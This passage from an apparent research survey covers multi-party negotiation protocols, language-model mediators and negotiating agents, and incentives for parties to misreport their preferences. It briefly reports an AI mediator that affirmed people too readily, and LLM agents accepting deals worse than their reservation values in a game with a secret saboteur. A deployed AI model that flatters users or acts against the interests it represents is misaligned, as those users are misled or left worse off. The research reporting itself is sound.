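Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues present MiCRO as a test of how demanding a set of scenarios is, and conclude that the field needs harder scenarios. MiCRO's results come from small domains with mostly additive utilities. Festen's railway scenario is closer to a rugged n-ary utility function, but its 655,360 contracts would still fit easily in a computer's memory.

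Even if MiCRO agents could rank 10¹⁵ contracts, they would need too many rounds to reach agreement. Suppose three agents have unrelated preferences over N contracts. After each has made k different offers, the expected number of contracts in the top k of all three lists is k³/N². This reaches 1 when k is about N^(2/3). That is roughly 170 offers per agent for the largest domain in the 2017 comparison, but 10 billion for 10¹⁵ contracts. At the speed of the SAOP agents in that comparison, 10 billion rounds would take almost four years.

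An agent could instead rank a random sample of a million contracts, since it can still work out the utility of any offer it receives. By the same reasoning, three such agents would agree after roughly 10,000 offers each, on a contract in about the top 1% for every party. With complete rankings, the agreed contract would be in about the top 0.001%. The difference in utility could be large on a rugged utility function, because a random sample will probably miss the narrow peaks where the best contracts are.

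## Language models as negotiators and mediators

All the protocols described so far need a list of issues and possible values before the talks begin. Language models can work with drafts and reasons in ordinary language, so the parties don't need such a list. If the bicycle firms can't agree on March or May, a mediator that flips yes/no issues can only offer one of the two. A language model could suggest delivering a third of the batteries in March and the rest in May, even though nobody had listed that option.

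The mediator can also infer preferences from what the parties write. The retailer can explain that it sells most of its expensive bicycles in spring instead of putting a number on premium cells in March. But if the possible contracts are open-ended, nobody can identify the best one, so researchers can't calculate an optimality rate. They either ask people how much they like a draft or go back to small games with hidden scores. Ordinary language is also ambiguous, so two parties may approve the same sentence but disagree about what it commits them to.

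### The Habermas Machine

The best-known early mediator of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used it to help small groups of people discuss political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
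2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predictions.
4. The participants rank the most promising statements themselves and privately criticize the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank those too.
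6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

This resembles the single negotiating text, but the predicted rankings let the mediator screen many drafts without asking anyone. The voting rule also prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers trained one randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups to mediate, and promised that person a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length.

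The criticisms improved the drafts. In three sets of groups, between 64% and 68% of final choices went to the revised statement. People might favour whatever they see last, so the researchers had some groups rank new statements written with and without the criticisms. These groups ranked the statements written with the criticisms higher.

The groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of discussions in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so private mediation in general, rather than the language model, may have caused the convergence.

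Minority opinions kept their influence on the text. They made up 29% of opinions on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Critics question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not its purpose, so a system that optimizes for consensus may undermine people's autonomy. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by pointing out that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

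A bigger limitation for negotiation is that participants give up nothing by endorsing a statement. A statement also doesn't need everyone's approval to win, so it can win even if one member would refuse to be bound by it.

### Mediating real and simulated bargains

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 participants negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one of the two conditions, a language model then interviewed each party confidentially and proposed a better deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Both accepted 87% of the time, and they rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs who kept their first deal.

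Both parties are protected because either can reject the revision and keep the original deal. The high acceptance rate therefore suggests that people often leave joint gains unclaimed and that a language model can find some of them. It doesn't measure how much value remained unclaimed after the revision. If there were more parties, more of them could veto each proposal.

A mediator that works this way has to understand what each party wants. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested a system that prepares people for a negotiation in private conversations. Its estimates of their preferences had 36% lower error than human mediators' estimates. It also affirmed what people told it too readily, but changing its prompts cut the rate of excessive affirmation from 36.6% to 16.8%, which matched the human mediators' rate.

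In larger groups, a mediator must also decide when to speak. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model facilitators in groups of three people, whose tasks included dividing real money under rules that prevented an even split. One facilitator followed instructions written by experts for each task. The other followed a single set of rules that a language model had learned from earlier conversations. The second facilitator used 29% fewer words, and participants reported less friction while rating their groups about as productive. This comparison doesn't show whether the groups would have done just as well without a facilitator.

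An earlier study with the same first author did include groups without a mediator, but the parties were simulations. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ProMediate*, had Claude Sonnet 4 play the parties in six negotiation exercises. The mediator, GPT-4.1, used either a simple prompt or a "social" one that told it to look for problems such as misunderstandings and anger. The table gives the rise in consensus during the talks, in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations:

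| Parties' behaviour | No mediator | Simple mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The study concludes that mediation helps most in the hardest conflicts. But in percentage points, the social mediator helped competing parties no more than accommodating ones. It also did worse than no mediator when the parties avoided difficult topics, perhaps because it interrupted them while they were settling the easier ones. Both models are now old, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute levels.

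The consensus scores are also a weak substitute for utility. GPT-4.1 assigned them by reading the transcripts, and tone was one of its criteria, so a friendlier conversation could score higher without producing a better contract.

### Agents that negotiate for their owners

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read drafts and write replies. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining bottleneck and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Negotiation researchers had already tried a similar approach in games with hidden scores.

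*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early test. Six parties negotiate five issues about a project such as an airport, with 720 possible contracts. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total that it will accept. After 24 rounds of talks, the project's proposer names a final contract. The negotiation succeeds if the contract meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the project's funder.

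About 55 of the 720 contracts pass this test, so a random choice would succeed 8% of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model in the original study, succeeded in 81% of games with the best prompt and satisfied all six parties in 33%. Its success rate fell to 30% when stricter minimums left only 17 acceptable contracts. A greedy proposer cut the rate from 81% to 27%. These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites a reproduction study as a warning that such results can depend on the model and the details of the setup.

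Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran a similar game with newer models. Five parties negotiate five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 contracts. A contract needs four votes out of five within 15 rounds, and there is no mediator. One party secretly wants the talks to fail, but every game has a contract that meets the reservation values of the other four. The models played 200 games each:

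| Model | Games with agreement | Agreements with a vote below reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |

A high agreement rate can be a bad sign. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning nearly always reached a deal, but in two thirds of its deals a party voted for a contract that was worse for it than no agreement. The models tested were all small or fast, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

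Gemini and Grok with reasoning had the opposite problem. Two of the honest parties had instructions to bargain hard, and they rejected 72% to 81% of the proposals that met their reservation values, often to hold out for a better offer. Either of them could block a contract together with the saboteur.

The agents rated how much they trusted each other and carried the ratings from one game to the next, so they could usually identify the saboteur after a few games. The ratings alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the ratings in their proposals and votes, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

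### How much value the agents leave behind

Agreement rates are a poor measure of how good the agreements are, and most of the detailed evidence on quality comes from two-party negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gains. After accounting for delay, they captured only 66.2%, because they took about three rounds on average. Perfectly rational agents would have needed 1.25 rounds and kept 96.4%.

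*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 tasks in which a buyer and a seller negotiate, and the agents rarely found Pareto-optimal contracts. The most successful model, a version of Claude, came within a small margin of the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

Negotiation outcomes also depend on what the agents know about each other. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents trade two resources. In one condition, each agent knew only which resource the other valued more. In another, it knew the other's exact values. Knowing the exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72% to 86% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%. When the second agent had more opportunity to exploit the first, knowing the exact values led GPT-6 Sol to make more than twice as many counteroffers that increased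 its own gain but reduced the total gain.

This supports the usual reason for keeping utility functions private, and also gives mediators a role. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that tried to maximize total gains, subject to both agents' acceptance. When it had exact values, it produced nearly optimal outcomes in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with less information. A mediator can use private information to find a good trade without giving the other party a chance to exploit it. It is not yet known whether this advantage would hold with five or ten parties.

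### One agent for everyone

A simpler option is to let one agent act for all the parties. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this with giving each user a separate agent. They used four simulated settings in which people share something scarce:

- researchers share a budget for AI computation
- programmers share a queue for adding code before a release
- patients share a clinic's calendar
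- friends or colleagues share a food order or a booking

The table shows results for two models in the first three settings. The computation and code figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking anyone they displaced. The agents in each team could send each other messages.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
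|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. When the number of agents sharing the computation budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

The single agent sees every request and makes the decisions itself, and no user can veto the result, so it isn't a mediator in the sense used here. It could raise the group's total by giving one user less than that user would accept. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when agents share a resource without a protocol. Any agent in a team could place a group order before reading the others' messages, whereas under stacked alternating offers no order would bind the group until everyone had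 accepted it.

Some of the remedies support this reading. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46%. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent.

In the computation setting, Paliskara and colleagues also tested a role closer to a mediator, a team leader with no jobs of its own. In some versions, the leader could only give advice. Teams with a leader did better than those without one in every version. But the leader aimed to maximize total value and didn't need the users' consent, so the test provides little evidence about whether parties with a veto would have accepted its plans.

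### Linked issues and reservation values

The games in Abdelnabi et al., Sarker et al. and Erdogan et al. all use additive utilities. No study seems to have tested language-model negotiators on n-ary utility functions. In the computation setting of *Worse Together*, the second stage of a job may require the first, but this dependency links parts of one user's job rather than issues in a contract. Robu and Klein's mediator handles linked issues but doesn't use a language model.

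The two approaches could complement each other. A language model could turn a party's explanations into constraints, and a search algorithm could then look for contracts that satisfy them. The parties would not have to search a rugged contract space through conversation, but the model would still have to estimate each constraint's weight.

None of these studies guarantees that an agreement meets every party's reservation value. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, includes a rule in the buyer's prompt against accepting any price above its limit. Such an instruction isn't enough, because Sarker and colleagues' agents also knew their limits and some still voted for contracts that fell short of them. Their four-out-of-five rule can also bind a party that voted no.

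When utilities are numbers, ordinary software can rule out any deal worth less to a party than its reservation value, as the bidding agents of Lopez-Carmona and colleagues do, and the protocol can require every party to accept. For a contract in ordinary language with no agreed scoring, the closest substitute is to let the people it will bind accept or reject the final version, as in Yang and Nyarko's experiment, though this protects them only if they understand what they are signing.

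## Incentives to misreport preferences

A mediator has to rely on the parties' reports. A party can refuse any contract below its reservation value and still try to get a better one by misreporting its preferences, for instance by marking a mild objection as strong. A report is *truthful* if it matches the party's own utility function. Most of the results described so far come from agents that report truthfully and may not hold if the rules reward misreporting.

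### Dominant strategies, equilibria and the price of anarchy

A strategy is *dominant* if it is at least as good for a party as any other, whatever the other parties do. A combination of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no party can do better by changing its own strategy alone. A protocol is incentive-compatible if it is a Nash equilibrium for every party to be honest, and strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for every party.

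An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues define the *price of anarchy* as the social welfare of the best possible outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. In the earlier dilemma between annealing and hill-climbing, where the only equilibrium was for both agents to hill-climb, it was 0.98/0.86, or about 1.14. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest doesn't reduce social welfare. If negotiation fails in the worst equilibrium and everyone gets zero, the ratio is infinite.

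### Marking every vote as strong

Klein and colleagues removed that dilemma by moving the annealing into the mediator and asking agents to mark each vote as strong or weak, but the marks created a new dilemma. When one agent marked every vote as strong and the other was honest, the exaggerator got 0.93 of its best possible result and the honest agent got 0.66 of its own. When both agents were honest, each got 0.84.

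The advantage comes from the scoring rule. Votes count from 1 for a strong accept down to −2 for a strong reject, and a change passes if the total is zero or more. Suppose the assembler exaggerates and the maker is honest. If the assembler slightly likes a change and the maker slightly dislikes it, honest votes would total −1, but the assembler's false strong accept raises the total to 0 and the change passes. If the maker strongly likes a change and the assembler slightly dislikes it, honest votes would total 0, but the assembler's false strong reject lowers the total to −1. The change then fails unless the annealing rule happens to let it through.

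An agent also does better by exaggerating when the other agent exaggerates, scoring 0.81 instead of 0.66, so exaggeration is the dominant choice between these two strategies. When both agents exaggerate, every disputed change has a total of −1 and the marks carry no information. Social welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.92, a price of anarchy of about 1.08.

Adding more parties wouldn't remove the incentive to exaggerate preferences. Whenever a mediator adds up votes, a stronger vote can only move the total towards the result the voter wants on that proposal.

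### Keeping contested wins level

Klein and colleagues' solution limits how often one agent can get its way over the other's objection. An agent has a *contested win* when the mediator accepts a change that it supports and the other agent opposes. The *parity rule* keeps the difference between the two agents' contested wins within a fixed limit throughout the negotiation. The experiments used a limit of three, so an agent that was three wins ahead couldn't get another until its opponent had won one.

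This table shows an agent's own result with and without the rule:

| Agent's votes | Other agent's votes | Without parity | With parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Exaggerated | Honest | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Honest | Exaggerated | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Exaggerated | Exaggerated | 0.81 | 0.79 |

With parity, honesty becomes the better choice whether or not the opponent exaggerates. Against an honest opponent, an agent gets 0.84 by being honest and 0.78 by exaggerating. Against an exaggerator, it gets 0.81 and 0.79 respectively. When both agents are honest, the rule lowers social welfare only from 0.99 to 0.98.

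Both agents have to win disputed changes at about the same rate, so an exaggerator uses many of its wins on changes that barely help it. An honest agent can win a disputed change only through the annealing rule, because the exaggerator's objections are all strong. The honest agent's strong accept then gives a total of −1, and its weak accept gives −2. At a mediator temperature of 0.5, for example, the rule would accept the first 14% of the time and the second 2%. The honest agent therefore wins mostly when it has a lot to gain.

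The limit has to apply throughout the negotiation. Klein and colleagues also considered equalizing only the total number of contested wins, but exaggerators still won more than their share.

Honesty remained the better strategy whether the exaggerator lied all the time, at random or only near the end. The parity rule may also invite a different lie, the false objection, which Klein and colleagues did not test. If both agents like a change and one expects the other to vote "strong accept", the first agent could falsely vote "weak reject". The total would be 0, so the change would still pass, but it would count as a contested win for the other agent and use up one of the other agent's tokens. The liar would risk losing the change if it had guessed wrong, so it would try this on changes it only slightly liked.

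The rule was also tested with only two agents. In a larger group, a change may have several supporters and several opponents, and it isn't obvious who has won against whom. Keeping a separate count for every pair would require 45 counts for ten parties. If any one of them could block a change, the negotiation would probably stall, because almost every change in a group of ten overrides somebody.

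### Capping the number of strong votes

A simpler remedy is to give each agent a fixed number of strong votes, but Klein and colleagues found that this did not work for two agents. A low cap leaves honest agents with too few strong votes to show which changes matter most, so social welfare falls. With a higher cap, an exaggerator can save its strong votes until the end, when its opponent may have few left, and use them to shift the draft in its own favor.

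Fujita and colleagues nevertheless found a cap on strong votes useful in their 2011 work on splitting a negotiation into groups of issues. Social welfare fell when all the agents exaggerated, and rose again when each agent was limited to 250 strong votes. With ten groups and 50 proposals for each, an agent casts 500 votes, so the cap would make half of them weak, which is about the share of weak votes that honest agents cast in the work of Klein and colleagues.

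The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Klein and colleagues compared an exaggerator's result with an honest agent's, which shows whether an agent gains by lying. Fujita and colleagues measured the group's welfare when everyone lies, which shows how much of the lost welfare a cap can recover. Fujita and colleagues did not test whether a single exaggerator gains under the cap, and they acknowledge that an agent could save its strong votes for the end. They also chose a cap of 250 because it worked best in their experiments, so a mediator would have to find a suitable cap for each new kind of negotiation.

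### Selfish bids that contain no lies

In a bidding protocol, an agent can gain an advantage without declaring anything false, because it chooses which regions to bid for. With the quality factor described earlier, for example, an agent that sets α to 1 chooses its bids only for their utility. Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues first published some of the results on this kind of selfishness in *Avoiding the prisoner's dilemma in auction-based negotiations for highly rugged utility spaces* (2010), and Lopez-Carmona and colleagues later analysed it more fully.

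In a six-issue negotiation, one agent's α varied while the other five agents shared a common setting. The agent did best relative to the others with α = 1, whatever setting they used. The same was true in 1,000 further runs for each setting, when the others chose theirs at random. But when the other five all used a setting above 0.8, the talks failed whatever the sixth agent did.

This makes α = 1 look like a dominant strategy, but the comparison left out failed negotiations. It therefore shows that selfish bids earn more when there is a deal, without counting the deals they prevent. A second experiment is more informative. It compares what selfish agents get with what they would get by using the setting that is best for the group, while the remaining agents use that setting. A value of 2 means that selfishness doubles an agent's utility. A short correlation length again means a rugged utility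 function, and "annealing" and "independent sets" are the two ways of finding bids described earlier:

| Correlation length | Annealing, one selfish agent | Annealing, two | Independent sets, one selfish agent | Independent sets, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 or 3.1 | Talks fail | Talks fail | Talks fail | Talks fail |
| 4.0 | 1.54 | Talks fail | 2.01 | Talks fail |
| 4.3 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
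| 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 5.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Agents have an incentive to be selfish only on utility functions of intermediate ruggedness. On smooth functions, they gain little from selfishness because everyone already gets nearly the best possible result. On the most rugged functions, a single selfish agent ruins the negotiation for everyone, including itself.

At a correlation length of 4.0, the game is closer to chicken than to a prisoner's dilemma. A single selfish agent does very well, but if a second is also selfish, every agent gets nothing. An agent should therefore cooperate if it knows that another is being selfish. But the agents choose their bids at the same time and can't see who else is being selfish, so more than one may be. If all six choose α = 1, the negotiation fails, and no agent can rescue it by changing its own setting. This is an equilibrium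 with zero welfare, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

### A mediator with its own quality score

Lopez-Carmona and colleagues changed how the mediator chooses a deal, so that agents would no longer gain from bidding selfishly. Their mediator normally picks the overlap with the highest product of utilities, which favours agents that bid only for their highest peaks. The new versions give more weight to agents with wide bids. They raise each agent's utility to a power between 0 and 1, equal to the average width of its bids divided by the highest average among the agents.

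Suppose the assembler's bids are on average four times as wide as the maker's, so the exponents are 1 for the assembler and 0.25 for the maker. The first deal is worth 80 to the assembler and 40 to the maker, and the second is worth 40 and 90. The ordinary product is higher for the second deal, at 3,600 against 3,200. The weighted product is higher for the first, because 80 × 40^0.25 is about 201 and 40 × 90^0.25 is about 123.

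This weighting alone did not remove the gain from selfishness. An agent could also get around it by adding a few very wide bids of little value to raise its average. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues therefore replaced average width with average quality, which also takes utility into account. They had the mediator use its own α to calculate the quality of every bid, instead of accepting the agents' scores. The mediator then used the results to decide which combinations of bids to examine. This greatly reduced the gain from selfishness at the two correlation lengths where it had been a problem, and worked best when the mediator's α was 0.

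With α = 0, quality equals width, so the final weighting is the same one that failed. The improvement must therefore come from the earlier step, where the mediator now examines wide bids first. Agents can also use the trick of adding wide bids of little value again, although they might then be bound by one of those bids.

The next table shows the cost. It gives the median optimality rate when all the agents use the setting that is best for the group, first with the original mediator and then with a mediator that uses α = 0:

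| Correlation length | Annealing, original | Annealing, new | Independent sets, original | Independent sets, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 33% | 63% | 55% | 52% |
| 3.1 | 53% | 57% | 68% | 60% |
| 4.0 | 77% | 63% | 95% | 81% |
| 4.3 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 97% |
| 4.6 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 5.9 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

With annealing, the new mediator helps on the most rugged functions, because fewer negotiations fail, but it loses up to 23 percentage points on smoother ones. With independent sets, the largest loss is 14 points, at a correlation length of 4.0. That loss may be overstated, because the original mediator reaches 95% in this comparison but reached at most 84% at the same correlation length in the earlier experiment, whatever the setting of α. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues don't explain the difference.

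If the utility functions are known to be smooth, the mediator could keep the original rule, since agents gain almost nothing by being selfish. Otherwise, it must weigh a guaranteed loss among cooperative agents against the risk that selfish ones will ruin the negotiation.

The new rule can also penalize an honest party. A mediator can't tell whether an agent sends narrow bids because it is selfish or because only a few contracts suit it. A manufacturer whose factory has a single free week in March would lose influence for a reason it can't control.

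### Declaring false utilities

An agent can also lie about the utility of its bids, which is the only number it declares that the mediator can't check. The mediator can verify a bid's width by counting the contracts in each box, and a false quality score has no effect if the mediator calculates its own.

The bicycle firms' bids from the earlier example show which lies work. Their first overlap is worth 55 to the maker, 60 to the assembler and 55 to the retailer, and the second is worth 75, 40 and 35. The totals are 170 and 150, so if all three firms bid honestly, the mediator chooses the first, although the maker prefers the second.

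Suppose the maker multiplies both of its declared utilities by ten. The protocol of Ito and colleagues chooses the deal with the highest total, and the totals would become 665 and 825, so the second deal, which the maker prefers, would win. Under the product rule of Lopez-Carmona and colleagues, this lie multiplies both products by ten and doesn't change which deal wins. But the maker can still change the result by exaggerating only its utility for the second deal. If it declares 150 instead of 75, the product for that deal rises from 105,000 to 210,000 and exceeds the 181,500 for the first.

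Lopez-Carmona and colleagues tested this kind of selective exaggeration with six agents and six issues. One agent multiplied the utilities of its best bids by 10,000 while the other five were honest. The table shows its utility relative to what it got by being honest, in the two settings where lying paid most:

| Share of bids exaggerated | Annealing, correlation length 4.0 | Independent sets, correlation length 4.3 |
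|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| 25% | 1.51 | 1.35 |
| 12.5% | Talks fail | 1.16 |

An agent that exaggerates a few bids makes the mediator concentrate on them, which helps the agent if one of them leads to a deal. If it exaggerates too few, the mediator may find no overlap with the other agents' bids. As with selfish bidding, agents gained nothing by lying when utility functions were smooth, and lying usually made the negotiation fail when they were very rugged.

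The remedy is to rescale each agent's utilities before comparing deals. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues tried dividing them by the agent's highest declared utility, replacing them with ranks, and mapping them onto a fixed range. All three reduced the gain from lying, but only the fixed range made it negligible.

In the example, suppose the mediator maps each firm's utilities onto a range from 1 to 2. Each firm has two bids, so its better bid scores 2 and the other scores 1. The product is then 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 for the first deal and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for the second. The maker's bids get the same scores whether it declares 75 or 150, so it gains nothing by lying.

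If the second deal really were worth 750 to the maker, the scores would be the same and the mediator would still choose the first deal, even though the second would have by far the higher total and product. Rescaling prevents lies about the strength of a preference by ignoring much of the honest information about it too. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues measured how much the liar gained but not how much rescaling reduced social welfare. They conclude that rescaling makes the protocol incentive-compatible, but their evidence is a simulation of one kind of lie, and an agent with many bids could still misstate the ones in the middle of its range.

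### Charging parties for their influence

Economists often use payments to encourage honesty, but charging each party what it declared for the chosen deal rewards understatement. Suppose each point in the example is worth €1,000. An honest assembler would pay 60 points for a deal worth 60 to it and gain nothing. If it declared 45, the first deal would still win by 155 to 150, and the assembler would keep 15 points. But if the retailer also understated its value, declaring 40 instead of 55, the first deal's total would fall to 140. The second would win, and the group would lose 20 points.

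Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders name a price for each possible outcome. They found that an equilibrium can be inefficient even when bidders know one another's values. This can't happen when a single object is for sale, because anyone who valued it more than the winner could profitably outbid the winner.

*Clarke payments* remove the reason to understate. Each party pays for the harm that its participation causes the others, measured by their declared utilities. If the mediator chooses deal x, party i pays

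(the highest total the others could get from any deal) − (the total the others get from x)

The first term doesn't depend on anything party i declares. After the payment, the party is therefore left with

(its own utility from x) + (the others' total from x) − (a fixed amount)

The party does best when the sum of the first two terms is as high as possible. The mediator maximizes the same sum if the party has told the truth. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, whatever the others declare. The Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, works on the same principle.

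When all three firms are honest, the first deal wins and nobody pays. If the maker declares 150 for the second deal, it gets that deal, but the others' total falls from 115 to 75, so the maker pays 40. It is left with 75 − 40 = 35 points instead of 55. The assembler also gains nothing by understating, because its payment is already zero.

### Where the money comes from and goes

Clarke payments usually don't balance. Suppose the second deal really is worth 100 points to the maker. It now has the highest total, 175, and the maker pays 40, the combined loss of the assembler and the retailer. Giving them the money would reward them for exaggerating their losses. If the assembler declared 64 for the first deal instead of 60, the second would still win, by 175 to 174, and the maker's payment would rise to 44. The money therefore has to leave the group. After the payment of 40, the three firms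 have 135 points in total, less than the 170 they would have had from the first deal with no payments.

In other negotiations, the mediator has to add money. Suppose a seller would accept €300 for a battery and a buyer would pay up to €350. To make honesty a dominant strategy for both, the mediator has to charge the buyer the seller's minimum and pay the seller the buyer's maximum. It collects €300, pays out €350 and loses €50. More generally, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that two parties with private information can't always reach a fully efficient agreement without an outside subsidy, as *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* recounts.

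Fujita and colleagues describe a related method for two parties. Each agent has a limited budget and must pay the other before the mediator accepts a change that benefits the payer at the other's expense. Payments stay within the group, but the recipient has a reason to overstate its loss. Fujita and colleagues left the extension to larger groups for future work.

### Why an imperfect search weakens the payments

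The argument for Clarke payments depends on the mediator finding the deal with the highest total declared utility. With rugged utility functions and many parties, the mediator usually has to use an approximate search.

Suppose the mediator in the original example checks only some of the eight combinations of bids, misses the first overlap and chooses the second deal. To set the maker's payment, it then looks for the best deal for the other two firms, and this time it finds the first overlap. The maker pays 115 − 75 = 40 and ends with 35 points, although it bid honestly. If the maker had withheld its bid for the second deal, only four combinations would have remained, and the first deal would have been the only one to find. The maker would then have received 55 points and paid nothing.

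When the mediator's search can miss deals, an agent may gain by influencing which deals it finds, and the best way to do so may be to hide or distort a bid. The payments also require more computation, because the mediator has to repeat the search once for each party, leaving that party out.

Parties can also lie together. The assembler and the retailer can each add 50 points to their declared values for the first deal when the second deal is worth 100 to the maker. The first deal then wins with a total of 270, against 175 for the second. Neither of them pays anything, because the first deal would still have won if either one's declaration were left out.

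### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Without payments, there are strict limits on what any protocol can achieve. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that a rule for choosing one outcome can't have all of these properties:

- It can produce at least three different outcomes.
- It works for every possible ranking of the outcomes by the parties.
- It involves no chance.
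- It is strategy-proof.
- It is not a dictatorship, in which one party always gets its favourite among the possible outcomes.

Asking parties for numbers instead of rankings, or holding several rounds of votes, doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any set of moves the parties might make. Contract negotiations have far more than three possible outcomes, so a protocol can avoid the theorem only by limiting the preferences it has to handle or by using chance.

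Clarke payments exclude many possible rankings because they assume that every party would rather pay less and that money is worth the same to it under every contract. Holding a separate majority vote on each yes/no issue also requires limits on preferences. If every party's utility is additive, this method is strategy-proof, because a vote on the date can't affect the price or the quality. In the original bicycle example, however, these votes would produce "March, €300, premium", which the maker would refuse. The method also stops working when issues depend on each other. For example, a retailer that wants premium cells only with March delivery can't vote on quality without guessing the result of the vote on the date.

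The mediator of Klein and colleagues uses chance when it accepts some rejected drafts, and the mediator of Lopez-Carmona and colleagues uses it when it samples combinations of bids, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. However, Gibbard showed in 1977 that even with chance, a strategy-proof rule based on rankings has to be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either lets one party's ranking alone decide the result or chooses between only two fixed outcomes. Picking a firm at random and giving it its favourite contract would be strategy-proof, but it could easily leave the other two with nothing.

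The good results for honesty in both protocols are consistent with these theorems. Under a strategy-proof rule, honesty must do at least as well as every possible lie, for every possible utility function. The experiments show only that honesty did better on average, over random utility functions, than the few lies the researchers tried.

An agent can mark every vote as strong, or inflate the value of a few favourite bids, without knowing much about the other agents. A large contract space may make cleverer lies harder to plan, since those require such knowledge, but it doesn't protect these protocols from the simpler ones.

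A final vote on whether to sign the draft agreement is strategy-proof, without payments or randomization, if a single refusal means no agreement. Only two outcomes are left at that point, so each party does best to accept the draft if it is worth more to that party than its reservation value and to refuse it otherwise. The vote protects every party from a bad contract, but it doesn't stop anyone from manipulating the earlier votes or bids that produced the draft.

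## Fairness of the agreement

Even a contract that every party would sign can give almost all the gains to some of them. Suppose three parties have only three possible contracts, and each party gets 0 without an agreement:

| Contract | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum | Nash product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 216 | 3 |
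| C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 210 | 5 |

Every party prefers each of these contracts to no agreement, and all three are Pareto-optimal, so neither test helps to choose between them.

### Fair procedures and fair outcomes

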